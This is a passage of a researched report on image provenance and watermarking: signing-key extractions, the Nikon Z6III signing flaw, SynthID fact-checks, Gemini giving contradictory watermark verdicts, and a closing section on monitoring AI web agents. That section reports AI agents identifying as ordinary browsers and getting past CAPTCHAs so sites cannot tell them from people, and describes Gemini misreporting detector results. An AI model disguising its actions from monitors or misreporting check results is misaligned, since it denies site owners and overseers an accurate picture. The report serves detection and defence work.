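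Removing a manifest takes no skill, because a screenshot doesn't copy it. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes the trade-off that anyone can verify a manifest but can also detach it from the picture. Once the manifest is detached, the checking tool finds no record, whether the picture is real or generated.

An attacker can then attach a new record. Anyone can create a certificate in any name, so the list of trusted signers is the main defence. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) signed AI-generated images with a certificate they had made themselves. The public Content Credentials Verify tool warned that the issuer was unrecognised but still displayed the record's assertions, so viewers have to notice and understand the warning.

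The list gives less protection against a trusted program that signs inaccurate records. Young and colleagues note that if someone pastes AI-generated pixels into a picture, the program's record may not mention AI. People can also add manifests to old files and include false information.

On an ordinary computer, the owner can modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key to put a genuine signature on a false record.

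### Photographing a screen

A forger can also get a genuine signature by using a signing camera to photograph a fake on a high-resolution screen. This exploits the blind spot that Böhme and Kirchner acknowledged. Every assertion in the manifest may be accurate, because that camera did take a picture at that time. Cryptography can't remove the blind spot, because the deception happens before the light reaches the sensor.

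Camera makers can measure more than brightness and colour. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's 3D verification can confirm that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers photos but not video.

A depth check makes this trick harder, but it only measures whether the scene is flat. It can't distinguish a real event from a staged one, and an honest photograph of a poster also shows a flat scene. The check may be less useful for our photographer's distant crowd, because differences in depth are harder to measure from far away.

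### Canon's extracted key

Canon offered a signing system, Original Data Security, long before C2PA. It added an authentication code to each picture, and buyers could check the code with a Canon kit. In November 2010 the Russian forensic software company ElcomSoft announced that it had broken the system. According to its *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures, which Canon's kit accepted as original.

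Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) explains that the secret used to sign photos was readable in the camera's working memory. The signed forgeries included images of astronauts planting a Soviet flag on the Moon and the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle.

Canon's system used an HMAC, a code that the same secret key both creates and checks. C2PA signs with a private key and checks with a public one, so a checking tool doesn't need the private key. But a C2PA camera that signs its own pictures still needs access to the private key, and an attacker who extracts it can make forged pictures pass verification, as ElcomSoft did with Canon's system.

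The break also weakened genuine evidence. ElcomSoft said news agencies including the Associated Press used the system, and its chief executive asked, "how do we know that others haven't been doing this for years?" If forgers can use a stolen key to put valid codes on fakes, a valid code no longer helps a photographer defend a real picture.

About half a year later, ElcomSoft wrote that Canon had done nothing about the flaw. It also announced that it had extracted the signing key from Nikon's image authentication system, and that Nikon's software had accepted its forgeries. ElcomSoft said it had informed Nikon and received no response. These accounts of how Canon and Nikon responded come from ElcomSoft, which was advertising its own discovery.

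### Nikon's signature on a picture it didn't take

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA support to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack reported that he could make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken.

The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The user can choose a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) from the memory card as one of the exposures. Horshack explained in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) that the camera would accept a raw file from any Z6III, including one without C2PA.

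PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes a test with two cameras. The tester photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a camera that didn't sign pictures. He then moved the memory card to a signing camera and used the file in a multiple exposure. That camera attached valid credentials to the result.

Horshack then removed the need to photograph anything. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he wrote a program that converted ordinary image files into Nikon's compressed raw format. He inserted the converted data into a raw file from the non-signing camera, and the signing camera produced a signed image from it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows the resulting signed AI picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Because the picture was an exact digital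 copy, it had none of the flaws that can reveal a photograph of a screen.

Horshack didn't need the private key, because the camera signed image data without checking where it came from. Even perfect protection for the key wouldn't have prevented this.

Nikon responded much faster than ElcomSoft said it had in 2011. It confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service, and then emailed customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Genuine photographs from that period also lost their proof, and Nikon told customers they could no longer use it as evidence of provenance. If a key is stolen, an issuer might try to save older pictures by showing that their signatures predate the theft. Nikon couldn't do the same because the flaw had existed since the launch.

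The revocation didn't immediately stop the forgeries. According to PetaPixel, cameras that already had certificates could still sign pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Checking tools also didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned on that check, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to turn it on by default. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures.

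Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. Canon's and Nikon's experiences suggest that a signing system should be judged partly by how it recovers from a break. C2PA has a way to withdraw trust from a compromised camera, but it works only if the checking tools use it.

### Sixty possible results

Young and colleagues' study for Microsoft examines when a checking tool can safely show the public a result. Microsoft has a stake in the findings. According to its blog post *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the company built an early provenance prototype in 2019 and co-founded C2PA in 2021.

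The study assumes that a company creates a picture and signs it online, in a secure data centre. The company also adds a watermark containing an ID number, stores a copy of the manifest under that number, and records a perceptual hash as the picture's fingerprint. A checking tool looks for the manifest, watermark and fingerprint. The manifest can match the picture, not match it, or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results, including "no access" when the check itself fails.

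Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of these results that attacks and errors could produce. They rate 20 as high-confidence, meaning the picture and its assertions are exactly what the signer signed.

| What the checking tool finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest whose hash matches the picture | 16 | High |
| No matching manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | High |
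| Anything else | 40 | Low, or no conclusion |

The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls the figure of 20 out of 60 sobering. But the figure counts kinds of results rather than pictures, so it isn't a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall into the group with no usable signal until C2PA is more common. They worked through the 60 combinations by reasoning rather than by attacking real files, and describe the list as illustrative.

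### Why link the watermark to the record?

In this design, the watermark points to a signed record. If a website removes the manifest but leaves the image data unchanged, the checking tool can read the ID number from the watermark, fetch the stored manifest and compare the hashes. If they match, the tool recovers everything the manifest contained, which is far more than a watermark can hold.

Linking also protects against forgery. A forger who copies a watermark to another picture also copies its ID number, which leads to the manifest of the original picture. The hashes won't match, so the tool won't authenticate the forgery.

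But the hashes also won't match after ordinary recompression or a screenshot. In both cases, the tool finds a watermark and a stored manifest that doesn't fit the picture. Young and colleagues class these results as low-confidence and recommend that public tools avoid showing them to people who might trust them too much. A tool that followed this advice would rarely show a forger's claim, but it would also show nothing for many genuine pictures from social media. Fingerprints can help investigators find similar pictures in such cases, but a person has to check the matches.

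### Reversal with an honest record

The study's reversal attacks exploit the difference between what a record contains and what people see. Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, gives an example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. A real photograph of a sporting event shows 80% of the crowd cheering for the home team. Someone who wants to claim that the crowd is fake uses an AI tool to slightly alter one person in the corner. Current methods would then classify the picture as AI-generated, even though the size of the crowd is real.

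The attacker hasn't forged anything, because the AI tool's watermark and manifest are both genuine. A checking tool that reads only the watermark misleads viewers, but one that follows the watermark to the manifest shows them how small the edit was.

This defence fails if the editing tool doesn't record the area it changed, or if that record is later lost. An attacker could take a screenshot of the edited picture, which removes the manifest but may leave the watermark intact. The study's recommended tool would then show no result, but a public detector that reports only watermarks would still return a positive result that the attacker could cite.

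An attacker can try to pass off an AI image as a photograph by signing a screen capture of it with a stolen certificate. If nobody has noticed the theft and the certificate is still on the trusted list, even a careful checking tool may display the false claim that a camera took the picture.

Young and colleagues also describe an attack on dates. Many cameras store the time of capture in unsigned EXIF metadata, which an attacker can change to make a photograph of a current event look old. A tool that displayed the altered date beside signed information could make the date seem more trustworthy than it is, so they recommend keeping the two apart.

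### When the record and the watermark disagree

The study's procedure skips the watermark check as unnecessary once the tool finds a valid manifest with a matching hash. The study's 60 combinations don't include a valid manifest paired with a watermark that leads to a manifest for a different version of the picture. But an attacker can create this conflict by passing a watermarked AI image through an editing program that signs a new manifest.

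Nemecek and colleagues built a simpler version of the conflict. They generated 500 images with the public model SDXL, added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, and signed each image twice. One manifest disclosed that AI had generated the image. The other recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the field for the image's source, as the C2PA specification allowed.

The Verify tool identified the example image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest. When the same image carried the misleading manifest, the tool presented it as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. The tool didn't check for the watermark, although the watermark detector could still read 99.9% of the bits on average. The watermark also survived JPEG compression, a 10% crop and a simulated screenshot applied before signing, with at least 90% of the bits correct in every image.

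Nemecek and colleagues propose comparing each image's manifest with its watermark. Their procedure flags any image that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest with no AI disclosure. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, which shows that the comparison is easy to program. But the researchers chose the signals in every image themselves, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed unless the detector misread a watermark.

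The test included no camera photographs and no planted watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues call a picture with conflicting signals an "authenticated fake", which is accurate only if the watermark is right. Someone could plant an AI watermark in a real news photograph and then save it with a signing editor. The procedure would flag that photograph too and label it a fake, as the attacker wanted.

A provenance record and a watermark can conflict even when neither is false. An editor may have retouched an AI image and recorded only the retouching, or a photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust. An investigator can infer from the conflict that the record is incomplete or the watermark is misleading, but she needs other evidence to decide which.

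The order of events can provide some of this evidence. Planting a watermark changes the pixels, so doing it after the camera signs the picture breaks the match with the hash. If a picture has both an intact camera record and an AI watermark, either the watermark was there before the camera signed or the detector is wrong. The camera may, for example, have photographed a watermarked AI image on a screen. If someone plants a watermark in our photographer's picture, she can answer with the original file, which still has a valid camera record and no watermark. This helps only if she kept the file and people trust her camera.

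The standards have been slow to cover such conflicts. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) found that C2PA allowed a manifest to refer to other copies of a file but had no binding rule for using the reference when validation failed. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to look for existing watermarks before issuing a manifest. This would catch careless signers, but it might also help someone who plants watermarks, because the program could copy a false claim of AI origin into a signed record.

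It would also not help with images that never had a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators. They consider a misleading manifest more dangerous when the image has lost its watermark than when the manifest and watermark conflict, because no second signal remains to contradict the manifest.

### Better hardware, certificates and displays

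Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results. This is a problem because people need signed camera pictures to defend real events against claims of fakery. High-confidence results are easiest to achieve for AI images from companies that sign honestly in their own data centres.

For cameras and phones, the study recommends secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that the owner can't easily alter. An enclave can hold the signing key and run the program that writes the manifest. Young and colleagues add that the device must also protect whatever goes into the enclave, as the Nikon case shows. They consider this manageable on current phones, which can detect whether someone has disabled the operating system's protections. It is much harder on computers, where owners have nearly unlimited control.

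Apple (2026) describes Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that tries to secure that path by having the sensor sign its own data. Apple's cloud service then develops the data into a picture that nobody can alter, and viewers can compare it with the edited version. If the design works as Apple describes, inserting a file after the sensor, as Horshack did, shouldn't produce a valid reference image. The comparison would also show when an AI edit is trivial.

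InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the familiar objection that someone could photograph a screen, and pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. At launch, the mode wasn't available in China, and users in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them.

Apple also plans to add SynthID to most images that people edit with its AI tools. Many real photographs could then carry a watermark that viewers associate with AI. Only those taken in Reference mode would have a signed original for comparison.

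The study also proposes grading certificates. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing environment was, and a certification programme that began in 2025 checks products against the standard. A platform could then treat a signature from a data centre differently from one made on a home computer. But there is no agreed way to show these levels to the public, and Young and colleagues expect confusion if every platform chooses its own.

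They also want platforms to preserve manifests and let people inspect the edited areas. The Decoder, citing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, wouldn't commit the company to following the study's recommendations across its products. A written statement said only that product groups had taken part in the study and would act on its findings.

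Hany Farid, who wasn't involved in the study, told the same magazine that industry-wide adoption would make it significantly harder to deceive the public. He expected skilled individuals and governments to get around the tools, but thought the plan would still deal with a good share of misleading content. A more sceptical 2025 commentary from the research organisation RAND, which Nemecek and colleagues cite, argues that C2PA can't be a sufficient defence because adoption is voluntary.

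Microsoft helped found C2PA, which is a reason to read the study's preference for it with some care. But the central technical argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's role: a signed hash can show that a picture is an exact copy, which a watermark that tolerates changes can't do. A signed hash still can't stop a camera's owner from acting dishonestly, and Young and colleagues recommend making secure offline signing widely available in places with poor internet access, even though they trust it less than signing in a data centre.

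## What has happened with AI labels and detectors in public use?

People have removed visible AI logos from generated videos and added them to real ones. A public detector has flagged photographs whose owners deny using AI. Invisible watermarks have helped fact-checkers expose several prominent fakes. As of December 2026, no publicly confirmed case exists of someone forging an invisible watermark to discredit a real picture, although researchers have shown it is possible.

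Signed provenance records have had less chance to help the public. Adam Rose notes in Poynter (2026) that few devices or social media platforms fully support them. Even when a picture has one, an email program or news feed may not be able to display it. Most people therefore depend on logos, watermarks and detectors.

### Removing and adding the Sora logo

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025. Every video carried a visible watermark (a small cloud with cartoon eyes) and a C2PA manifest. Within days, about half a dozen websites offered to remove the watermark. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes a test of three, all of which removed it cleanly in seconds. Hany Farid told the outlet that this was predictable, because the same thing had happened within hours of earlier releases.

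Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that she had also seen tools defeat the metadata by changing a video's hue and brightness. Even a slight change of colour breaks the match with a signed hash. She pointed to an AI-generated video of a woman on a train proposing to a stranger. One copy had almost 5 million likes on TikTok and no watermark.

Other people added the Sora logo to real videos, according to the technology site Lifehacker. Adding a logo is easier than removing one, because a removal tool has to generate a replacement for whatever the logo covered, while anyone with a video editor can lay a copy over real footage. The logo doesn't depend on a secret key, so a viewer can't tell a genuine one from a copy. Viewers who have learned to look for the logo may dismiss real footage as AI-generated without checking anything else.

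OpenAI had a better way to settle such cases. It said at the launch that its internal image and audio search tools could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. Such a search compares a video with the generator's past output, so it could identify a Sora video without its logo and give some reason to doubt a logo on footage that matched nothing. But journalists couldn't use these tools to check disputed videos themselves.

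Neither Farid nor Tobac thought easy removal was a reason to give up watermarks. Tobac called them the bare minimum and wanted social media companies to check uploads too. A logo still informs viewers when nobody has removed it. Farid expected someone to release a comparable generator soon without such safeguards, and its output would carry no logo.

### Fakes that SynthID exposed

Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, has done better in public than Sora's logo. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*,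 the watermark had survived screenshots as people shared the picture across platforms.

Fact-checkers have used the watermark in the same way on other political pictures. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that SynthID identified a supposed photograph of the British home secretary as made with OpenAI's tools. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what it checks.

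These results are useful, but they are little guide to how well SynthID would withstand a determined attacker. Nobody seems to have tried to remove the mark from the McConnell picture, and surviving a screenshot shows robustness rather than security. The public record is also biased towards successes. A fact-checker can find and report a watermark that is still there, but if someone has removed it, she can't tell whether the image ever had one.

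After US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, two pictures of him showed that exposing a fake can be easier than confirming a real photograph. SynthID helped expose a fake photograph of him flanked by federal agents. But when Donald Trump posted a picture of Maduro in handcuffs, journalists hesitated to accept it as real, and *The New York Times* found AI detection tools of little help, as Rose recounts.

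### How widely people use SynthID

Google said it had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time it added image checks to its Gemini chatbot. By May 2026 the total was more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre (2026), *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. By 7 October it had passed 180 billion images and videos, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). The last two figures imply that Google marked roughly 570 million images and videos a day between those dates.

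On 7 October Google also opened its standalone SynthID Detector to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Journalists and researchers had been testing it since May 2025. Until then, people had to know which company might have made a picture, because Gemini could recognise only Google's marks and OpenAI's site only OpenAI's. The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple's will follow soon. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, notes that users have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. This excludes people without one, but makes it easier for Google to limit the repeated queries that help an attacker.

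People now use these checks often enough for rare errors to matter. In May 2026 Google said the checks had been used 50 million times since they came to Gemini, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. By October the company was receiving a million requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. At that volume, if one answer in 10,000 were wrong, there would be 100 wrong answers a day.

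A SynthID mark can come from an AI edit to a real photograph, so Simons's claim that the mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file is too strong. Google's sample result describes a file as edited with Google AI. The detector can highlight the parts of an image or video where it finds the mark, which may help a viewer recognise a small edit.

### Three answers about one picture

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, but in her version Levy Armstrong looked composed. Reporters at The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version to Gemini, and asked it to check for SynthID. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* gives the three answers they received that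 day:

1. The first attributed the White House picture and the cropped copy to Google AI, citing SynthID, and described Noem's version as apparently the original.
2. The second, a few hours later, didn't mention SynthID and called the White House picture an authentic photograph. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the question was about the picture of her in tears.
3. The third, less than an hour after that, cited SynthID again and concluded that Google AI had not made the picture.

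The picture was certainly altered. Levy Armstrong wasn't crying at her arrest, according to her lawyer, who was there, and the White House called the picture a meme. It is still unknown whether Google's AI altered it. Google couldn't reproduce the detector's first result and never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept concluded that the detector had either found a watermark that wasn't there the first time or missed a real one later.

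A third possibility is that the detector was right throughout and the chatbot misreported its results. People who check a picture through Gemini don't see the detector's output directly. Gemini checks for the watermark but also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. In the first test, Gemini had both versions of the scene to compare, so it could have inferred that one was altered and wrongly attributed the finding to SynthID. The second answer looks like a similar chatbot error, since it contained no SynthID result.

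A chatbot's judgement of a picture is a poor substitute for a watermark check. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), reporting for the news agency AFP, describe a viral fake photograph of a Philippine lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. When people asked the chatbot that had generated the photograph to verify it, the chatbot failed to identify it as fake. Full Fact (2026) found that several AI models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after Full Fact had written about that material.

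### A controlled test of Gemini

The cause of another set of wrong answers is much clearer. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories got contradictory results from Gemini for a single video. In *Warning*, Schenk describes how he then tested Gemini with files whose origin he knew. He had Gemini generate an image and a short video of a robot, and used a phone to photograph and film a person. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded two files, one after the other, and asked each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark.

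| First file | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI image | No watermark | False negative |
| AI image | Real photograph | Watermark | False positive |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark | False positive |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark | False negative |

Gemini gave the right answer about the first file in every chat and then repeated it for the second. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the problem with other files, in one case with an image followed by a video. The watermark detector evidently read the files correctly, because each kind of file got the right answer when it came first. Schenk suspected that the results were getting mixed up somewhere between the detector and the chatbot's reply. He advised people to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the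 problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

The same fault probably doesn't explain what happened to The Intercept. In the publication's first test, Gemini gave different answers for files in the same chat, whereas the fault in Schenk's case made the answers the same.

While the fault existed, anyone could have discredited a real photograph without altering it, by uploading an AI image, then the photograph, and publishing a screenshot of the second answer. No one is reported to have done this. But the fault shows that a forger doesn't always have to defeat the watermark, because the software that reports the result may be easier to mislead. A careful journalist would rerun the check in a new chat, or use the standalone detector, rather than rely on someone else's screenshot.

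### Five politicians' pictures

Two weeks after Google opened its detector to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that it had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they had not used AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Blaming a chatbot is harder here, because the complaint was about Google's SynthID detector itself. The detector may have found watermarks in pictures that had none, an ordinary false positive. Or someone in a politician's office, or a phone app, may have edited a picture with AI without the politician knowing, in which case the detector was right and the denial was mistaken. Politicians also have a reason to deny using AI, so a denial alone can't settle the matter, and Full Fact cautiously calls the images "apparently real".

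Google's update suggests that the detector or the wording of its results was at least partly at fault, but it doesn't prove that all five results were wrong. Five disputed pictures also aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require knowing how many real pictures the detector had handled correctly.

Nothing suggests that anyone planted watermarks in these five pictures. But a successfully planted watermark would produce much the same dispute, in which a respected detector gives a positive result and the person who posted the picture denies it. The lack of confirmed forgeries is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried. To confirm a forgery, an investigator would probably need the original camera file, without the watermark, and evidence of how the watermark got into the published copy.

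### When people misread a result

Detectors that don't use watermarks have made more obvious mistakes on real pictures. EDMO's *Audit*, a notice from the European Digital Media Observatory, reports that three of the five tools in NewsGuard's audit frequently mistook real images for AI-generated ones. The head of ZeroGPT, one of the companies involved, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause such errors, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. If he is right, the tools are especially unreliable on some of the pictures people most want to check.

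A real video showed Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, in a café. NewsGuard reports that a detector rated it 96.9% AI, apparently after someone had lightly edited it. People then treated the score as proof that he was dead. If the edit used AI, the detector may have picked up real traces of it; otherwise, the score was a false positive. In either case, the score didn't show that the scene was invented or that Netanyahu had died.

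AI editing can matter even when the scene is real. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, a sheriff's office in Utah promoted what it called a much clearer image of the suspect. It later acknowledged that AI seemed to have altered the image, possibly distorting his glasses and the design on his shirt. A label such as "edited with AI" would have been correct and important, because people were using those details to identify him. The same label on a holiday photograph might mean only that someone had removed a stranger from the background, so viewers need to know what changed to judge whether the label matters.

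This ambiguity also lets an attacker mislead people with a genuine watermark. Young and colleagues described how a trivial AI edit could make a real photograph test positive. The smallest edits may not work, because Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that minor alterations might not carry a detectable watermark. But an attacker with a public detector could make slightly larger edits until the detector found a watermark. The Netanyahu video is the closest published incident, although it involved a classifier's score rather than a watermark, and NewsGuard's account doesn't establish that anyone edited the video to trigger the detector.

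### Do people gain by calling real evidence fake?

People can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated without using a detector. Days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, a video emerged of an earlier encounter he had with federal agents. Many people replied on social media that it was AI-generated. Rose gives this as an example of the liar's dividend and argues that politicians and police have learned to dismiss inconvenient pictures in the same way. Such cases don't show whether these claims help the people who make them.

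Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from a written report or a video. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The researchers compared these participants' support for the politician with that of participants who saw a different response or none.

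They tested two ways a false claim might work. One created uncertainty by suggesting that people can't know what is true when so much information is fake. The other appealed to loyalty by presenting the story as an attack from the politician's opponents. When participants had read about the scandal, both versions increased support for the politician, among opponents as well as supporters. Both also helped the politician more than apologising or staying silent. General trust in the media didn't fall.

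The same claims were largely ineffective against video, which suggests that the liar's dividend isn't automatic. A politician who denies a written report can exploit readers' doubts about the journalist, but people who have watched him say something have to be persuaded that the recording itself is false.

Politicians may now find it easier to dismiss a real video as fake. Viewers have better reason to doubt a video than they did when Schiff, Schiff and Bueno published their results, because Sora 2 and similar tools have since let almost anyone make convincing video. The experiments also tested a politician's word alone. A politician who could cite a public detector that flagged the video as AI-generated would have what looked like independent evidence, and the experiments didn't measure how many more viewers that would persuade.

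## Do monitors of AI agent actions face the same problem?

Monitors of AI agents face both kinds of attack. An agent's action can pass as a person's, and someone else's action can look like the agent's. Unlike an image analyst, whoever runs an agent can record its actions as they happen, though the agent may be able to influence the record.

Most of the public evidence comes from websites, whose owners have to work out who or what is visiting. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bots made up 51% of web traffic in 2024. It divides AI visitors into four types: crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that index pages for AI search, assistants that fetch a page when a user asks a question, and browsing agents that carry out whole tasks. A shop might want to admit an agent that is buying something but block a crawler that is copying its catalogue.

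### Five traces of an action

A request for a web page normally includes a User-Agent header, a line of text that the visiting program sends to identify itself. For example, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users identifies itself as ChatGPT-User. The site also sees the network address the request came from, any account the visitor signs in to, and what the visitor does on the site. Logs preserve some of this information. Each of these traces can lead to both errors.

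| Trace | An agent's action passes as a person's | Someone else's action looks like the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | The agent gives the name of an ordinary browser | A thief's program gives the agent's name |
| Network address | The agent runs on its user's home computer | Another customer uses the same cloud provider |
| Account | The agent signs in as its user | A person uses an account set up for the agent |
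| Behaviour | The agent fills in a form much as a person would | A simple script visits the same pages as the agent |
| Logs | The log lists the action under the user's name | Someone adds an entry in the agent's name |

The declared name is the weakest evidence, because any program can give any name. Network addresses are harder to fake, but Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent's operator often rents addresses from a cloud company, so a published list of addresses does little to show who is using them. An account shows only that the visitor had the right credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent's actions as nearly impossible to tell apart from its user's when both work through the same web pages.

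*AI Identity* (2026) rejects behaviour as a way to identify an agent, because the same agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt. This is a good reason not to identify an agent by its decisions, but a site can sometimes recognise the software that carries them out, which is more regular.

### Agents that look like people

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to trace which web scrapers supply AI chatbots with pages. They set up 20 websites, each with ten details that changed for each scraper that visited. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, they began asking 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information came from the scraper that had received that version. The details worked like a watermark that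 the site's owner had planted to trace copies.

Of the 18 chatbots whose sources the researchers could trace, six repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers, such as Chrome or Safari. Among these six, Solar used only visitors of this kind, and Kimi used visitors with many different names. A site owner who blocked known AI crawlers by name would have missed the visits under browser names.

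The experiment shows which visitor an answer came from, but not who operated that visitor. A chatbot company could have obtained the page from another firm. Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated details that the sites had given to search engine crawlers. Where the researchers suspected that someone was falsely using a search engine's name, the network addresses indicated that the crawlers were genuine.

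An agent may also be truthful when it gives a browser's name. Meunier and Major note that it may be running the browser Chromium, and may say so to make sure that pages display properly. The header is then accurate but doesn't reveal that an AI is using the browser.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that a telecom company recognised with some effort. In September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, the company's sites began receiving a new stream of visits. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed the extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, while identifying themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

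Cequence, which sells protection against bots, reports that a browser update exposed a group of apparently automated visitors to one company's website. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of these visitors using it rose from almost zero to about 98% in 48 hours. One operator had evidently updated many browsers at once, which no single visit would have shown. The company let the traffic continue under monitoring because it seemed harmless.

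Researchers with no product to sell have also found that agents leave recognisable traces. From January to May 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six AI web agents to websites built for their study (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Some of the agents got past every defence in the test, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). But the researchers could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another by combining traces from the network connection, the request and the browser. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect, just as attacks on image traces often left new traces.

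The researchers took their examples of human visitors from their own computers. Real visitors use much more varied devices and settings, so a detector based on these traces might mistake more people for agents than the experiment suggests.

Many sites don't look for such traces. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten automated visitors that the company DataDome sent to each. DataDome also sells bot protection, and some of those sites may not have objected to bots.

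### Attackers who borrow an agent's name

During one week in October 2026, programs testing stolen usernames and passwords visited an online marketplace 414,210 times under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. According to Pogorelec, every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The programs made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Anyone who combined the two counts and identified agents by name alone would have wrongly attributed about 60% of the visits to agents.

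This is planting, although the attackers may have only wanted to get past a filter that admits well-known agents. The agent's developer could still get the blame, and its honest users could be locked out.

Other security companies report the same practice on a larger scale. HUMAN Security estimated in July 2025 that 5.7% of the traffic labelled as AI crawlers was fake, or more than 2 million requests a day. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts over 6 million requests from fake AI crawlers searching for passwords and other private files, and Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one attacker who used the names of 32 AI bots. All three companies sell protection against such traffic, so they have a reason to publish alarming numbers.

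Independent figures for how much bot traffic is fake vary widely. Forrester (2026), in *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, reports that share for his own new website. A new site probably gets few genuine visits from AI assistants, so a few fakes can make up most of the total. By contrast, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found little sign of impersonation in an academic institution's logs. It looked for bots that sent at least 90% of their requests from one network and treated the few requests from elsewhere as suspicious, which flagged 18 well-known bots. The institution may already have been filtering out most impostors.

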